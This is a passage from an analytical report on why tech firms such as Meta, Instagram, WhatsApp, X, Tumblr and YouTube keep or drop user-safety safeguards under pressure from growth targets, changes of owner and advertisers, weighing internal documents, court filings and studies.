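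The best evidence for Haugen's charge concerns groups. Facebook ended some of its limits on them after an internal study found a steep trade-off between group growth and harm reduction, according to Jackson. The company also refused to make permanent its limit on "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of two or more sharers. One of its data scientists had estimated in April 2019 that such a limit would reduce political misinformation by 25% in links and by half in photos. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company used the limit sparingly because it held back harmless posts as much as inflammatory ones. That is true of the measure, but Facebook would also have had reason to say it if its real objection were lost sharing.

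Politics explains Facebook's decisions at least as much as its growth targets do. The committee's staff concluded that Facebook failed to control the movement more because it feared angering Republican politicians than because it was pursuing engagement. An employee who left in 2020 had already complained that the company was rolling back working safeguards for fear of how the public and policymakers would react. The published documents also do not show that Facebook raised or missed its growth targets between the election and December. Its existing targets help to explain why it treated the measures as acceptable only in an emergency, but it ended and restored them as its view of the danger changed.

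It is also unclear how much harm the rollback did. Bagchi and colleagues studied views of more than a thousand news sources and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy ones fell by about 24% between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. They think the emergency measures probably caused the drop. But their study wasn't an experiment, Facebook has never published the dates of most of the measures, and the period includes weeks in December when several of the relevant measures were off.

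*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports an experiment that reduced volunteers' exposure to such sources by about 70% during the election period and found no measurable effect on their attitudes. This weakens the case for keeping the measures permanently. They may still have been useful in December, because exposure was highly concentrated and an average across volunteers could easily miss an effect on the few people preparing for violence.

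### Private accounts for teenagers

Growth had a clearer influence at Instagram, where staff estimated how much a safeguard would reduce growth and then recorded why the company had rejected it. The following account comes from the plaintiffs' brief unless another source is named.

In 2019 Instagram researchers interviewed users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought that younger users should start with private accounts, whose posts only approved followers can see. The researcher in charge recommended making this the default for teenagers and limiting group messages, tags and mentions from strangers. Instagram asked its growth team how default private accounts would affect its user numbers, and the team estimated a loss of 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. In April 2020 the company told its well-being researchers that it would not create any new default.

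The loss would have been small for Meta as a whole. Another internal document put the lifetime value of a user who joined Facebook at 13 at about $350, more than for any other teenage starting age. Losing 1.5 million teenagers would therefore cost about $525 million, spread over many years, while Meta's revenue in 2024 alone was more than $164 billion. This estimate is rough because it applies a Facebook figure to Instagram and ignores any friends who would have left too. But the same loss could ruin several years of work for a team whose job was to increase the number of teenagers on Instagram. Dividing a company's goals among teams can therefore make a safeguard look far more damaging than it is to the company.

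Instagram considered the proposal again in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams recommended launching private accounts by default. Only the growth team recommended waiting, because it expected the change to reduce daily teenage users by 2.2% after five years. Instagram didn't launch them that year, and the reason given in one internal message was that "the growth impact was too high".

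Instagram then adopted the safeguard in stages:

- In March 2021 it announced that adults could no longer send messages to teenagers who didn't follow them.
- Later in 2021 it began steering new users under 16 towards private accounts. The private option was already selected on a sign-up screen, but a teenager could choose a public account instead. Existing users kept their settings.
- In September 2024 it announced Teen Accounts, which put teenagers into private accounts with strict limits on messages. By the end of the year it had applied private settings to existing teenage users as well. Those under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen them.

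The early stages protected fewer teenagers than Instagram's announcements implied. In February 2022 staff discovered that adults were still sending half of all message requests to teenagers, partly because the block did not cover senders whose age Instagram could not predict. Many teenagers also went unprotected because they had given a false age. Internal estimates of the share of teenagers registered as adults started at 30% to 40%.

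Meta cites private accounts as proof that it doesn't put growth first, since it adopted them knowing that they could reduce engagement. It also says that 97% of US users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the Teen Accounts restrictions, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers have picked misleading fragments from millions of documents. Both sides therefore agree that private accounts threatened growth, but they disagree about why Instagram didn't apply them to every teenager until 2024.

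Two researchers gave another argument for waiting in an April 2020 note. They wrote that strict defaults would stop new users from forming good connections with strangers, which is a real loss to a teenager looking for others with the same hobby. But the brief alleges that managers had already made the decision and then asked the researchers for a story to justify it. Another employee complained that the 2021 version badly hurt teenage engagement and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics". If so, the measure worked poorly, but by then Instagram had limited it to new users who admitted to being under 16.

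The growth estimates explain the delay much better than they explain the eventual adoption. No published estimate shows that the growth lost to private accounts had become small by 2024. TikTok's decision in January 2021 to make accounts private for users aged 13 to 15 may have encouraged the first stages of adoption, because under the keep-or-drop rule a firm loses less by adding a safeguard that its rival already has. The school districts attribute Teen Accounts to five more years of public pressure, scrutiny and litigation. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but it is the most plausible explanation available.

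### Hidden likes and beauty filters

Instagram reversed two other protections in 2020, and the plaintiffs' brief quotes internal documents on both. In 2019 the company had begun testing hiding the number of likes on posts, because its research linked those counts to users comparing themselves unfavourably with others. The test made such comparisons less frequent, but it also reduced advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%, and Instagram shelved the idea. In 2021 it offered hidden likes as an opt-in setting, but only 0.72% of users turned it on, so this hardly restored the safeguard for the people the original plan would have covered.

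The second protection was a ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Instagram imposed it in October 2019 while consulting 18 experts, a large majority of whom recommended keeping the ban. Zuckerberg lifted it in May 2020, although he told staff not to promote the filters in Instagram's gallery of effects. A senior executive wrote to him in protest, mentioning a daughter who had been treated in hospital partly for body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance.

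The internal paper on the decision listed "competitiveness/growth" among its key considerations, out of concern that people would go elsewhere for the filters. This is weaker evidence than the test of hidden likes, because growth was only one of the considerations. In that test, Instagram measured both a benefit to users and a loss of revenue before it dropped the feature.

### "Take a Break"

In 2021, Instagram launched "Take a Break", an opt-in reminder to pause after a long session. Volichenko's team later measured how many teenagers used it. He testified that about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users took up Instagram's tools against excessive use, a share he called almost negligible. Fewer than 0.165% switched the reminder on and then took the break. The company rejected a proposal to turn the reminder on by default because it expected the change to hurt core metrics.

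Documents quoted in the plaintiffs' brief are consistent with his testimony. Instagram had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers would not use the reminder, and that an opt-in version would have no effect on time spent or revenue. The team planned to disregard any version that materially reduced the company's main metrics. At the launch, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. Both figures can be true, since about 200 of every 100,000 teenagers would switch it on and at least 180 of those would keep it on.

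The team could not test a default reminder for new teenage users, because managers regarded it as a "one-way door", a feature that Meta couldn't withdraw after launch without looking bad. This makes it harder to judge companies by the safeguards they drop. A company that expects more criticism for removing a safeguard may be less willing to try one, and a list of removals leaves out safeguards that were never tried.

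Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Encouraged Growth Over Child Safety, Ex-Meta Executive Testifies at Trial* (2026) reported that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, told the same jury the reminder was "designed to fail". Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that Meta employed hundreds of people on safety, some of whom he considered well qualified, and that he had not worked directly with Zuckerberg as a contractor from 2019 to 2021. Volichenko is the more useful witness on the reminder because he measured its use himself, although he joined the team after its launch.

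In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered some of this evidence and refused Meta's request to reject the states' claims without a trial. She wrote that Meta's documents supported the states' theory that its time limits were a "public relations stunt". At that stage a judge must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing the request, here the states, so she found that the facts were in dispute but did not decide whether Meta was liable. The trial, at which Béjar and Volichenko testified, began in August 2026.

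### The revenue limit on action against scams

In most of these decisions, outsiders have to infer how much growth Meta was willing to give up for safety. But internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025 included a specific limit. During the first half of 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking action that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. This capped the safeguard's cost before anyone had decided which advertisers to block.

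In the same documents, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. If such advertisements brought in money at the same rate in 2025, the team could have removed less than 2% of them by value before reaching the limit. Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and it charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices.

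Stone, Meta's spokesman, disputed both figures. He called the 10% estimate rough and too inclusive, and said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. If the limit was less strict than Reuters reported, the team may have removed much more than the calculation suggests.

The documents also contain an unusually direct comparison of the two sides of the keep-or-drop rule. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam advertisements, while the scam advertisements with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months. A company that considered only those two amounts would keep the advertisements. This is pressure to protect existing revenue more than to grow, and the two goals can conflict, because users who lose money to a scam may trust and use the app less.

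### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

Meta has for years kept at least one safeguard that reduces activity, WhatsApp's limits on forwarding. In 2018 false rumours about child kidnappers, many of which spread on WhatsApp, led mobs in India to kill people. That July WhatsApp began limiting users in India to forwarding a message to five chats at once, and in January 2019 it extended the limit to the rest of the world. The company later said that its limits had reduced forwarding by 25%, slightly more than the fall in total sharing that Twitter reported from its prompt to quote.

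WhatsApp then tightened the rules. In April 2020 it stopped users from forwarding a message to more than one chat at a time if the message had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards. Within weeks it reported a 70% fall in the spread of such messages. In 2022 it stopped users from sending any forwarded message to more than one group at a time. The limits were still in force in 2025.

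In 2022 WhatsApp also weakened the effect of its forwarding limits by raising the maximum size of a group from 256 people to 1,024. Someone who forwarded a new message to five full groups could now reach about 5,120 people, up from about 1,280. For a message that others had already forwarded, the new limit of one group kept the maximum audience in groups to about 1,020. The limits therefore still restrict chains of forwarding, but they restrict the first step less than in 2019.

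The limits probably survived because forwarding was worth little to Meta and dropping them would have been dangerous. WhatsApp carried no advertisements until 2025, so a lost forward cost it no advertising revenue, and a person who forwards less may open the app just as often to talk to family. In the keep-or-drop rule, v was low, and g was probably low too if the firm measured daily users instead of forwards. H was high because India was WhatsApp's largest market and its government was publicly demanding action after the killings. WhatsApp also had few alternatives. Only the sender and recipients can read its encrypted messages, so it cannot search them for false rumours as Facebook can search public posts.

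The evidence that the forwarding limits worked would be a good enough reason for a company to keep them whatever its targets, so their survival does not show on its own that the low commercial value of forwarding mattered. WhatsApp introduced advertisements in June 2025 but placed them in a separate tab, away from private chats, so forwarding still earns Meta little directly. If WhatsApp began to make money from what people forward, the limits would reduce its revenue more than they do now, even if they worked as well as before. Whether it kept them then may be a better test.

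## Changes of owner: Twitter, Tumblr and private equity

A sale can change three things that affect a company's safeguards. The new owner may have a different goal, such as selling more advertising or reselling the company within a few years. The company's finances may also change, often because the buyer borrowed to buy it and the company must now pay the interest. Finally, the new owner may have different beliefs about what counts as harm, and may see legitimate opinion in posts that the old managers removed as abuse.

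Financial pressure and an owner with different beliefs often come together, but they should have different effects. A company that is short of money will probably cut safety staff about as deeply as other staff, and it has little reason to abolish rules that cost almost nothing to enforce. An owner with different beliefs will change the rules even when that saves no money.

### Twitter's safety staff

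Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022 and renamed it X in July 2023. The best figures on the cuts to its safety staff come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can legally require online services to answer its questions. eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarises the company's answers, and the full report gives the numbers.

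| Staff worldwide | At the takeover | May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators employed directly | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators employed through contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| All trust and safety staff | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |

X lost most of the engineers who built its safety tools but at first kept most of the people who reviewed posts. Its median response to reports of hateful tweets slowed by 20%, and to reports of hateful direct messages by 75%. The delay for direct messages probably mattered more, because X relied entirely on user reports to find hate in them. The staff cuts could have caused both delays, but so could a rise in the number of reports.

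X also reinstated 6,103 banned accounts between November 2022 and May 2023. eSafety understands this figure to cover only Australia. Twitter had banned 194 of these accounts for hateful conduct. X told eSafety that it had given none of the reinstated accounts extra scrutiny.

eSafety and X were in a legal dispute over an earlier request for information, and some of X's first answers were wrong or incomplete. But the staffing figures are the company's own, and it had no obvious reason to exaggerate its cuts. They are more precise than the recollections of former staff. Yoel Roth, who ran trust and safety and resigned two weeks after the takeover, told Poynter (2023) that the company's trust and safety programme was now "nonexistent". Only one member of his core team of policy specialists and investigators remained, but X still had more than 2,800 people doing safety work.

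### Musk's reasons

Musk gave two reasons for his changes: free expression and cost. At a conference in April 2022, he said civilisation needed a trusted and inclusive public platform, and that he did not care about the economics of buying one. In November 2022, he said he had no choice but to lay people off because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day.

The purchase had made Twitter's finances worse, leaving it with about $13 billion of debt and interest payments of more than $1 billion a year. Its revenue in 2021 had been about $5 billion, and advertisers left after the takeover. On a commercial reading, Twitter cut whatever did not bring in money because it was heavily in debt, and "free speech" was a convenient way to describe the cuts.

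The staff cuts fit this reading well. According to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*, X cut around 80% of its total staff. It cut the same proportion of its safety engineers, so Musk doesn't seem to have singled out safety engineering. Some cuts would probably have come without him. The Washington Post reported in October 2022 that the previous managers had planned to reduce the payroll by about $800 million, or nearly a quarter of the workforce. Money for safety had also been tight under them. Roth said he could not get the budget to set up a fact-checking programme like Facebook's.

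Saving money doesn't explain the rule changes well. Twitter saved almost nothing by reinstating banned accounts, or by ending enforcement of its Covid-19 misinformation policy in November 2022. X also seems to have changed its idea of harm, judging by its own enforcement figures. Wired reported in 2024 that X had suspended about 2,400 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of that year, compared with about 105,000 in the second half of 2021. Its suspensions for all reasons rose over the same period, and Digiday put them at nearly 5.3 million for the first half of 2024. If X had merely lacked the staff to enforce its rules, it probably would not have suspended more accounts in total while suspending 98% fewer for hateful conduct.

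Reinstating popular accounts might have attracted users, so Musk could have had a commercial reason for it as well as his beliefs. If he expected it to increase revenue, he was wrong, as Social Media Today's *X continues to lose EU users* (2026) reports advertising revenue of $710 million for the first half of 2026, down from about $2.2 billion for the first half of 2022. He may not have knowingly given up money for his principles, because he had reportedly forecast that advertising revenue would reach $12 billion by 2028.

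Roth called Musk's attitude to safety work ambivalent. He recalled that in their first conversation, Musk readily said that he did not want Twitter to cause violence around Brazil's election. In *Inside the shifting plan at Elon Musk's X* (Robison, 2024), the source familiar with X's moderation took a harsher view, calling the published rules a "smokescreen" for whatever the owner wanted.

X's formal owner has changed twice since then. Musk's AI company, xAI, acquired it in March 2025, and xAI combined with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. Musk remained in control throughout, but X's goal may have shifted, because its posts now supply data for xAI's models. The deepest cuts to moderators came well after his takeover. X's reports under EU law listed 2,294 moderators in November 2023 and 1,059 in the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today, a fall of 54%. The November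 2023 figure is close to the 2,356 that X gave Australia for May 2023, so both probably cover the same worldwide workforce.

Another possible explanation for the later cuts is that software was replacing people. The Information's *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* reported that in 2025 X laid off half of an engineering team that worked on spam, influence campaigns and illegal content. The team had already shrunk from more than 100 people before the takeover to fewer than 20. The count is lower than the one X gave Australia, presumably because it covers fewer kinds of engineer. Musk wanted xAI's language model, Grok, to take over as many of X's engineering systems as possible. A former X employee told Robison that AI could judge whether a post broke the rules with about 98% accuracy, while no company's human moderators did better than about 65%. If that is right,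 X could employ far fewer moderators without protecting users less. But the employee gave no details of the test, and a system that is accurate on typical posts could still miss threats in a language it handles badly.

### What X built instead

X's main substitute for its old misinformation rules is Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections and other volunteers rate them. Twitter launched it as Birdwatch in January 2021, before Musk bought the company, and Musk renamed it and expanded it worldwide.

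The system does not publish a note just because most raters like it. It tries to find notes that people with opposing views both consider helpful, using a model that X has published:

predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ is the average rating, i(u) is how generous rater u tends to be, and f(u) and f(n) place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. If the people who like a note are all on one side, the last term accounts for its popularity. The term i(n) measures how helpful people in general find the note, apart from these effects, and X normally shows the note only if i(n) reaches about 0.4.

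This makes it hard for one political side to take over the system, but it also keeps most notes from being published. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. X displayed 8.9% of the human-written notes, and 5.7% of the human-written notes about politics. Many of the rest had too few ratings for a verdict. An earlier study by the research group DDIA found that the share of English notes that X published had fallen from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% (reported in Fortune, 2025).

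Notes often arrive late too. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear, although most people see a post within hours of publication. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the vote. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts had notes, which implies a sample of about 190. NewsGuard chose the posts itself and sells a competing way to judge reliability, but its result is close to R Street's figure for political notes.

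Community Notes may be weakening as well. In early 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, described it as in "gentle decline" and cited a working paper which found that volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes after Grok became available on X. R Street found that the number of human notes was roughly stable from September 2025, but much of the decline may already have happened by then. X began admitting AI accounts that month, and they wrote 12.7% of notes by March 2026. Their notes have done better than human ones so far, and X displayed 18% of them. X is still investing in the system. In July 2026 Musk said that X would message users about posts that receive notes (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

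Even a much faster Community Notes would not fully restore what Twitter dropped, because it can add context to a post but cannot suspend an account or respond to a report of a threat. It costs little, since volunteers do most of the work, and it adds less friction than removing posts did. In its 2025 risk assessment for the EU, X gives both of Musk's reasons for preferring such measures, describing its safeguards as proportional to its capacity and saying that it gives special consideration to freedom of expression.

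X also promised to rebuild some of its staff. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X vows 100-person content moderation office in Texas* (2024) reported that in January 2024 X announced a "Trust and Safety center of excellence" in Austin, with 100 full-time moderators focused on child sexual exploitation. The announcement came days before X's chief executive testified to the Senate on child safety. Robison found that planning had begun in spring 2023, so the hearing may explain when X announced the center but not why it first planned one. X originally planned to hire 75 people, test their work, and expand to 500 if they did well. By February 2024 about a dozen recruits were visible on LinkedIn, most of them from a contractor that supplies moderators to technology companies.

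X has not published a later headcount for Austin, so it is unclear whether the centre ever reached 100. X's EU reports show 1,235 fewer moderators in 2025 than in 2023, and a staff of 100 would have replaced less than a tenth of them.

### Tumblr's ban on adult content

Tumblr, a blogging site that had long allowed pornography, instead added a safeguard after changing owner. Verizon, a US telecoms company, acquired it in 2017 as part of Yahoo, and in December 2018 Tumblr banned most sexual images and nudity. This friction-adding safeguard led to an unusually large loss of traffic. Monthly visits fell by about 29%, from 521 million that December to 370 million in February, according to figures The Verge published from the traffic analysts SimilarWeb.

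Apple's removal of Tumblr from its App Store in November 2018, after child sexual abuse material appeared on the site, seemed to be the immediate trigger for the ban. But a former engineer told Vox that the company had been working on the ban for about six months, and that Verizon could not sell advertising next to pornography. If so, a new owner's commercial goal led Tumblr to adopt a safeguard, even though it drove away many users. In the keep-or-drop rule, Verizon would have put a low value, v, on activity it could not sell to advertisers, and a high value, b, on a site advertisers would accept. The ban was also crude. Its software flagged many harmless images, and the site lost communities of artists and of gay and transgender people who had used it to discuss sexuality.

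In August 2019 Verizon sold Tumblr, reportedly for less than $3 million, to Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com. Automattic's chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, was much more sympathetic to adult content, but he kept the ban for three years. In November 2022 Tumblr allowed nudity and sexual themes again, with labels that let users hide such posts. It still prohibited images of explicit sex acts.

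In a September 2022 post, *Why “Go Nuts, Show Nuts” Doesn't Work in 2022*, Mullenweg explained why he had not gone further. Apple's rules were strict, and Tumblr depended on mobile apps for most of its page views. Payment companies were hostile to pornography, and a site that hosted it would need to verify the age and consent of the people shown. He guessed that Apple tolerated explicit posts on Twitter and Reddit because they were too big to remove. Tumblr was too small to risk removal, and it was losing money.

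Automattic's purchase put people with different beliefs in charge of Tumblr, but the site still depended on the same outside companies. The partial relaxation of the ban was also not entirely voluntary. New York City's human rights agency had investigated whether the ban discriminated against gay and transgender users, and in a settlement in early 2022 Tumblr agreed to review old decisions and check its software for bias. Even if Tumblr had lifted the whole ban, some of the users it lost would probably not have returned, because they had found other sites.

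### YouTube and Meta under the same control

Such reversals are not rare at companies that keep the same owner, which suggests that a change of owner is not their main cause. Twitter itself had relaxed one important rule before Musk bought it. It told CNN in January 2022 that in March 2021 it had stopped acting against false claims about the 2020 election.

YouTube, which Google has owned since 2006, made a similar change in June 2023. It stopped removing videos that falsely alleged widespread fraud in past US presidential elections, having taken down tens of thousands since December 2020. YouTube argued that removing them curbed some misinformation but could also restrict political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It published no evidence for that judgement, which is hard to test from outside. The danger that had prompted the rule was probably lower two and a half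 years after the 2020 election, though another election was approaching. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had taken over only in February 2023, but he had helped to run the company under the old rule as its longtime head of product.

Meta made a larger reversal under the same controlling owner, Mark Zuckerberg. In January 2025 it announced that it would end its US fact-checking programme, loosen its rules on hateful speech worldwide, and stop using automated systems to search for less serious violations. Zuckerberg argued mainly that Meta's moderation made too many mistakes. The company was removing millions of items a day, and its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, estimated that one or two in every ten removals were mistaken. Zuckerberg said Meta would now need much higher confidence before taking a post down, and admitted that it would catch "less bad stuff" as a result.

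That is a real trade-off, and a company could reasonably choose to make fewer mistakes. Zuckerberg's case against the fact-checkers was weaker. He said they were "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created" (quoted in Salon's *Calling Mark Zuckerberg’s bluff on safety for Meta users*), but he offered no measurements.

Salon's article, an opinion piece by a campaign group, argues that Zuckerberg was giving in to Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. Several facts support this. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison a few months earlier, Meta gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Zuckerberg called the election a "cultural tipping point". Asked whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump replied, "Probably." But Zuckerberg had complained in August 2024, before the election, about government pressure to remove posts about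 Covid-19. Most likely, he had doubted moderation for some time, and the election made it safer and more profitable to act on those doubts.

Meta may also have gained user activity. It used to show fact-checked posts to fewer people, but it does not reduce the reach of posts with the volunteer notes that replaced fact-checks. At the same time, it began to recommend more political content, which it had previously limited.

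The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has often criticised platforms, did the largest study of the effects. It used AI models to classify nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports the counts. The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the rates in the last two columns are a better guide to how abusive the comments were.

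| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 100,000 comments before | Per 100,000 comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 82 | 136 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 314 | 536 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 714 | 713 |

Threats and hate became about 1.7 times as common per comment, but bullying did not change. The total number of threats, which matters most to the politicians, rose fourfold, but much of that increase came from the greater volume of comments. The study had no comparison platform, so it cannot separate the effects of the looser rules from those of the new recommendations or a tense year in US politics. The models were only about 79% accurate. Since roughly one comment in a thousand was a threat, misclassifying even a small share of harmless comments could seriously distort the count.

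Meta replied that its own data showed a stable prevalence of hate speech throughout 2025. This is compatible with the study, because abuse of politicians could rise sharply without affecting an average across all of Facebook. Meta also reported that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by about half by early 2025. But automatic removals of harmful content had also fallen by about half, from 35 million to 17.2 million in six months. If the same changes caused both declines, Meta may have made fewer mistakes by acting less often, without becoming more accurate.

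A survey by three campaign groups offers weaker evidence. Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025), in *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, report that 72% of 7,032 users thought harmful content had increased. The groups recruited respondents through their own mailing lists and social media accounts, after telling the public that the changes would be harmful. They acknowledge that the results do not apply to Meta's users in general.

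Meta's replacement for fact-checking is also small. It publishes about 240 notes a day in the US, according to a company spokesperson cited in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the 2026 midterms and found that about a quarter concerned US politics. Many added opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact. However, the notes can flag false posts by politicians, which Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to do. Meta still pays for fact-checking outside the US, but in September 2026 it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing it there. It is also cutting human review more broadly. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported that AI already did half of its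 content review.

Companies can therefore drop safeguards without a new owner. Twitter, YouTube and Meta all relaxed rules on political speech between 2021 and 2025, which suggests a shared cause, and US politics is the obvious candidate. Musk may have contributed to the later changes by showing that a platform could survive them, and Zuckerberg named X's Community Notes as his model. The change of owner best explains how fast and how far Twitter went. It lost four-fifths of its safety engineers in seven months, and nothing comparable happened at YouTube or Meta when they changed their rules.

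### Private equity buyouts

Twitter and Tumblr are only two companies, and Musk is an unusual owner. Private equity buyouts provide many more cases. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. A buyout changes a company's goal and finances but has little to do with anyone's beliefs about harm.

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, studied injuries at publicly traded US companies that private equity firms had bought. They used government injury records to compare the change at these companies' workplaces with the change at similar workplaces whose owners stayed the same. Injury rates fell by about 11% to 15% after the buyouts, and the improvement lasted.

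Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta (2024) found the opposite for patients in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*. They used records from Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, to follow patients who went into nursing homes for short stays. Homes owned by private equity admitted healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would mislead. Instead, the researchers compared patients according to whether the nearest home belonged to private equity, which affects where people go, because they tend to choose a home nearby, but should have little to do with how ill they are. By this method, going to a home owned by private equity raised a patient's risk of dying within 90 days by about 11%. These homes also had fewer nursing staff and complied less well with care standards. The estimate applies only to patients whose choice depended on distance, and it would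 be wrong if private equity firms had bought homes in areas where people were sicker in ways the records missed.

Both studies are carefully designed, and neither needs to be rejected. The most convincing explanation for their different results is who pays for the harm. An injured worker costs an employer money in lost days, higher insurance premiums and training a replacement, so an owner seeking higher profits has a reason to prevent injuries. A nursing home loses much less when a patient dies. Families find it hard to judge the quality of care, Medicare pays much the same for good care as for bad, and nurses are the largest expense. In the keep-or-drop rule, b and H are high for the employer and low for the nursing home, so a stronger desire for profit makes the employer more likely to keep safeguards and the nursing home more likely to drop them.

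The companies' earlier owners may also matter. The firms in the injury study had been listed on the stock market, where managers are under pressure to meet quarterly earnings forecasts. A buyout may have freed those managers to spend on safety measures that pay off slowly. Most nursing homes had not been under that pressure, and many had to pay more interest and rent after a buyout.

Like the first group, Twitter left the stock market, but its new debt probably cancelled any relief from quarterly targets. It was closer to the nursing homes in who bears the harm. Advertisers can punish a platform for abuse they notice next to their advertisements. They are much less likely to notice a slow response to a threat in a private message, and the person who received the threat has little power to punish the platform.

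## Sources of money: advertisers, payment companies and shareholders

Advertisers, payment companies and outside investors can't usually order a firm to keep or drop a safeguard, but they can change how much the safeguard is worth to the firm. An advertiser that fears appearing next to a scandal will pay more for a cleaner service, which raises the safeguard's commercial benefit (b in the keep-or-drop rule). An investor who wants faster growth raises the value the firm places on activity lost to the safeguard (v). A payment company can threaten to stop handling the firm's money, which greatly increases how much the firm would lose in a scandal (H).

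### YouTube's advertiser boycott

In March 2017 newspapers reported that advertisements for well-known brands were running next to extremist videos on YouTube. Most of the brands had bought them through automated systems and had not chosen the videos. The Guardian withdrew its advertising from YouTube, and more than 250 advertisers eventually joined a boycott, according to MarTech's *Timeline*.

Google, YouTube's owner, apologised within days. In *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, Schindler (2017) promised to remove advertisements from more hateful material and limited them to content that met a stricter standard unless the advertiser chose otherwise. In April YouTube stopped placing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 total views. In January 2018, after what it called extended conversations with advertisers and creators, Google (2018) raised the requirement for new channels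 to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year.

These rules mainly governed where advertisements could run. People could still watch a hateful video after it lost its advertisements, although its maker had less reason to produce another. One YouTube policy announced that June did affect viewers, by putting some inflammatory religious and supremacist videos behind a warning and removing their comments. But the announcement came two weeks after the terrorist attack at London Bridge, when the British government was also demanding action, so advertisers may not have been the main cause.

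A later boycott shows advertisers' influence on user safety more clearly. In February 2019 a YouTube user showed that people were leaving sexual comments on ordinary videos of children, and Disney, Nestlé and AT&T paused their advertising. Within two weeks YouTube had turned off comments on tens of millions of videos and announced that it would do so for most videos featuring minors. The change reduced activity on YouTube and protected children as well as brands.

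The 2017 boycott seems to have cost YouTube little. Tubefilter (2017) reported that total spending on YouTube stayed stable in March, even though its 200 largest advertisers spent less, and Johnson & Johnson was already returning by early April. Analysts had predicted a loss of about $750 million, or 7.5% of estimated revenue for the year, so YouTube was responding to the risk of a much larger loss than it suffered. It could also meet many of the advertisers' demands cheaply. YouTube said that 99% of the channels excluded by the 2018 threshold had earned less than $100 in the previous year.

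### Advertisers leave X

X lost far more money than YouTube and did much less to win it back. General Motors, Pfizer and other large companies paused advertising on Twitter, now X, soon after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. Apple, Disney and IBM did the same in November 2023, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the campaign group Media Matters reported that ads were appearing beside pro-Nazi material. X's revenue became public again in 2026, when its parent company SpaceX filed to sell shares. The annual figures in this table come from MediaPost.

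| Year | Advertising revenue | Change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.5 billion | |
| 2023 | $2.3 billion | −49% |
| 2024 | $1.73 billion | −62% |
| 2025 | $1.84 billion | −59% |

The small recovery in 2025 did not last. X earned $367 million from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, $83 million less than a year earlier, as MediaPost's *SpaceX Earnings Reveal X's Incredible Shrinking Ad Biz* (2026) reported.

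It is hard to say how much of this loss came from weaker safeguards. The filing, quoted by Fortune (2026), attributes the 2024 fall to "the loss of advertising partners" but doesn't explain why they left. Fortune (2023) reported that Musk blamed activists who had urged companies to stop spending. Some advertisers were reacting to Musk's own posts, which no moderation team could have prevented.

Still, X's staff cuts cost it more than they saved if they caused even a tenth of the fall in its advertising revenue. X cut about 1,200 trust and safety jobs in Musk's first seven months. If each job had cost $200,000 a year, which is probably too high because most of the remaining staff were contractors, the cuts would have saved about $240 million a year. Advertising revenue in 2024 was $2.8 billion below its 2021 level, and a tenth of that is $280 million.

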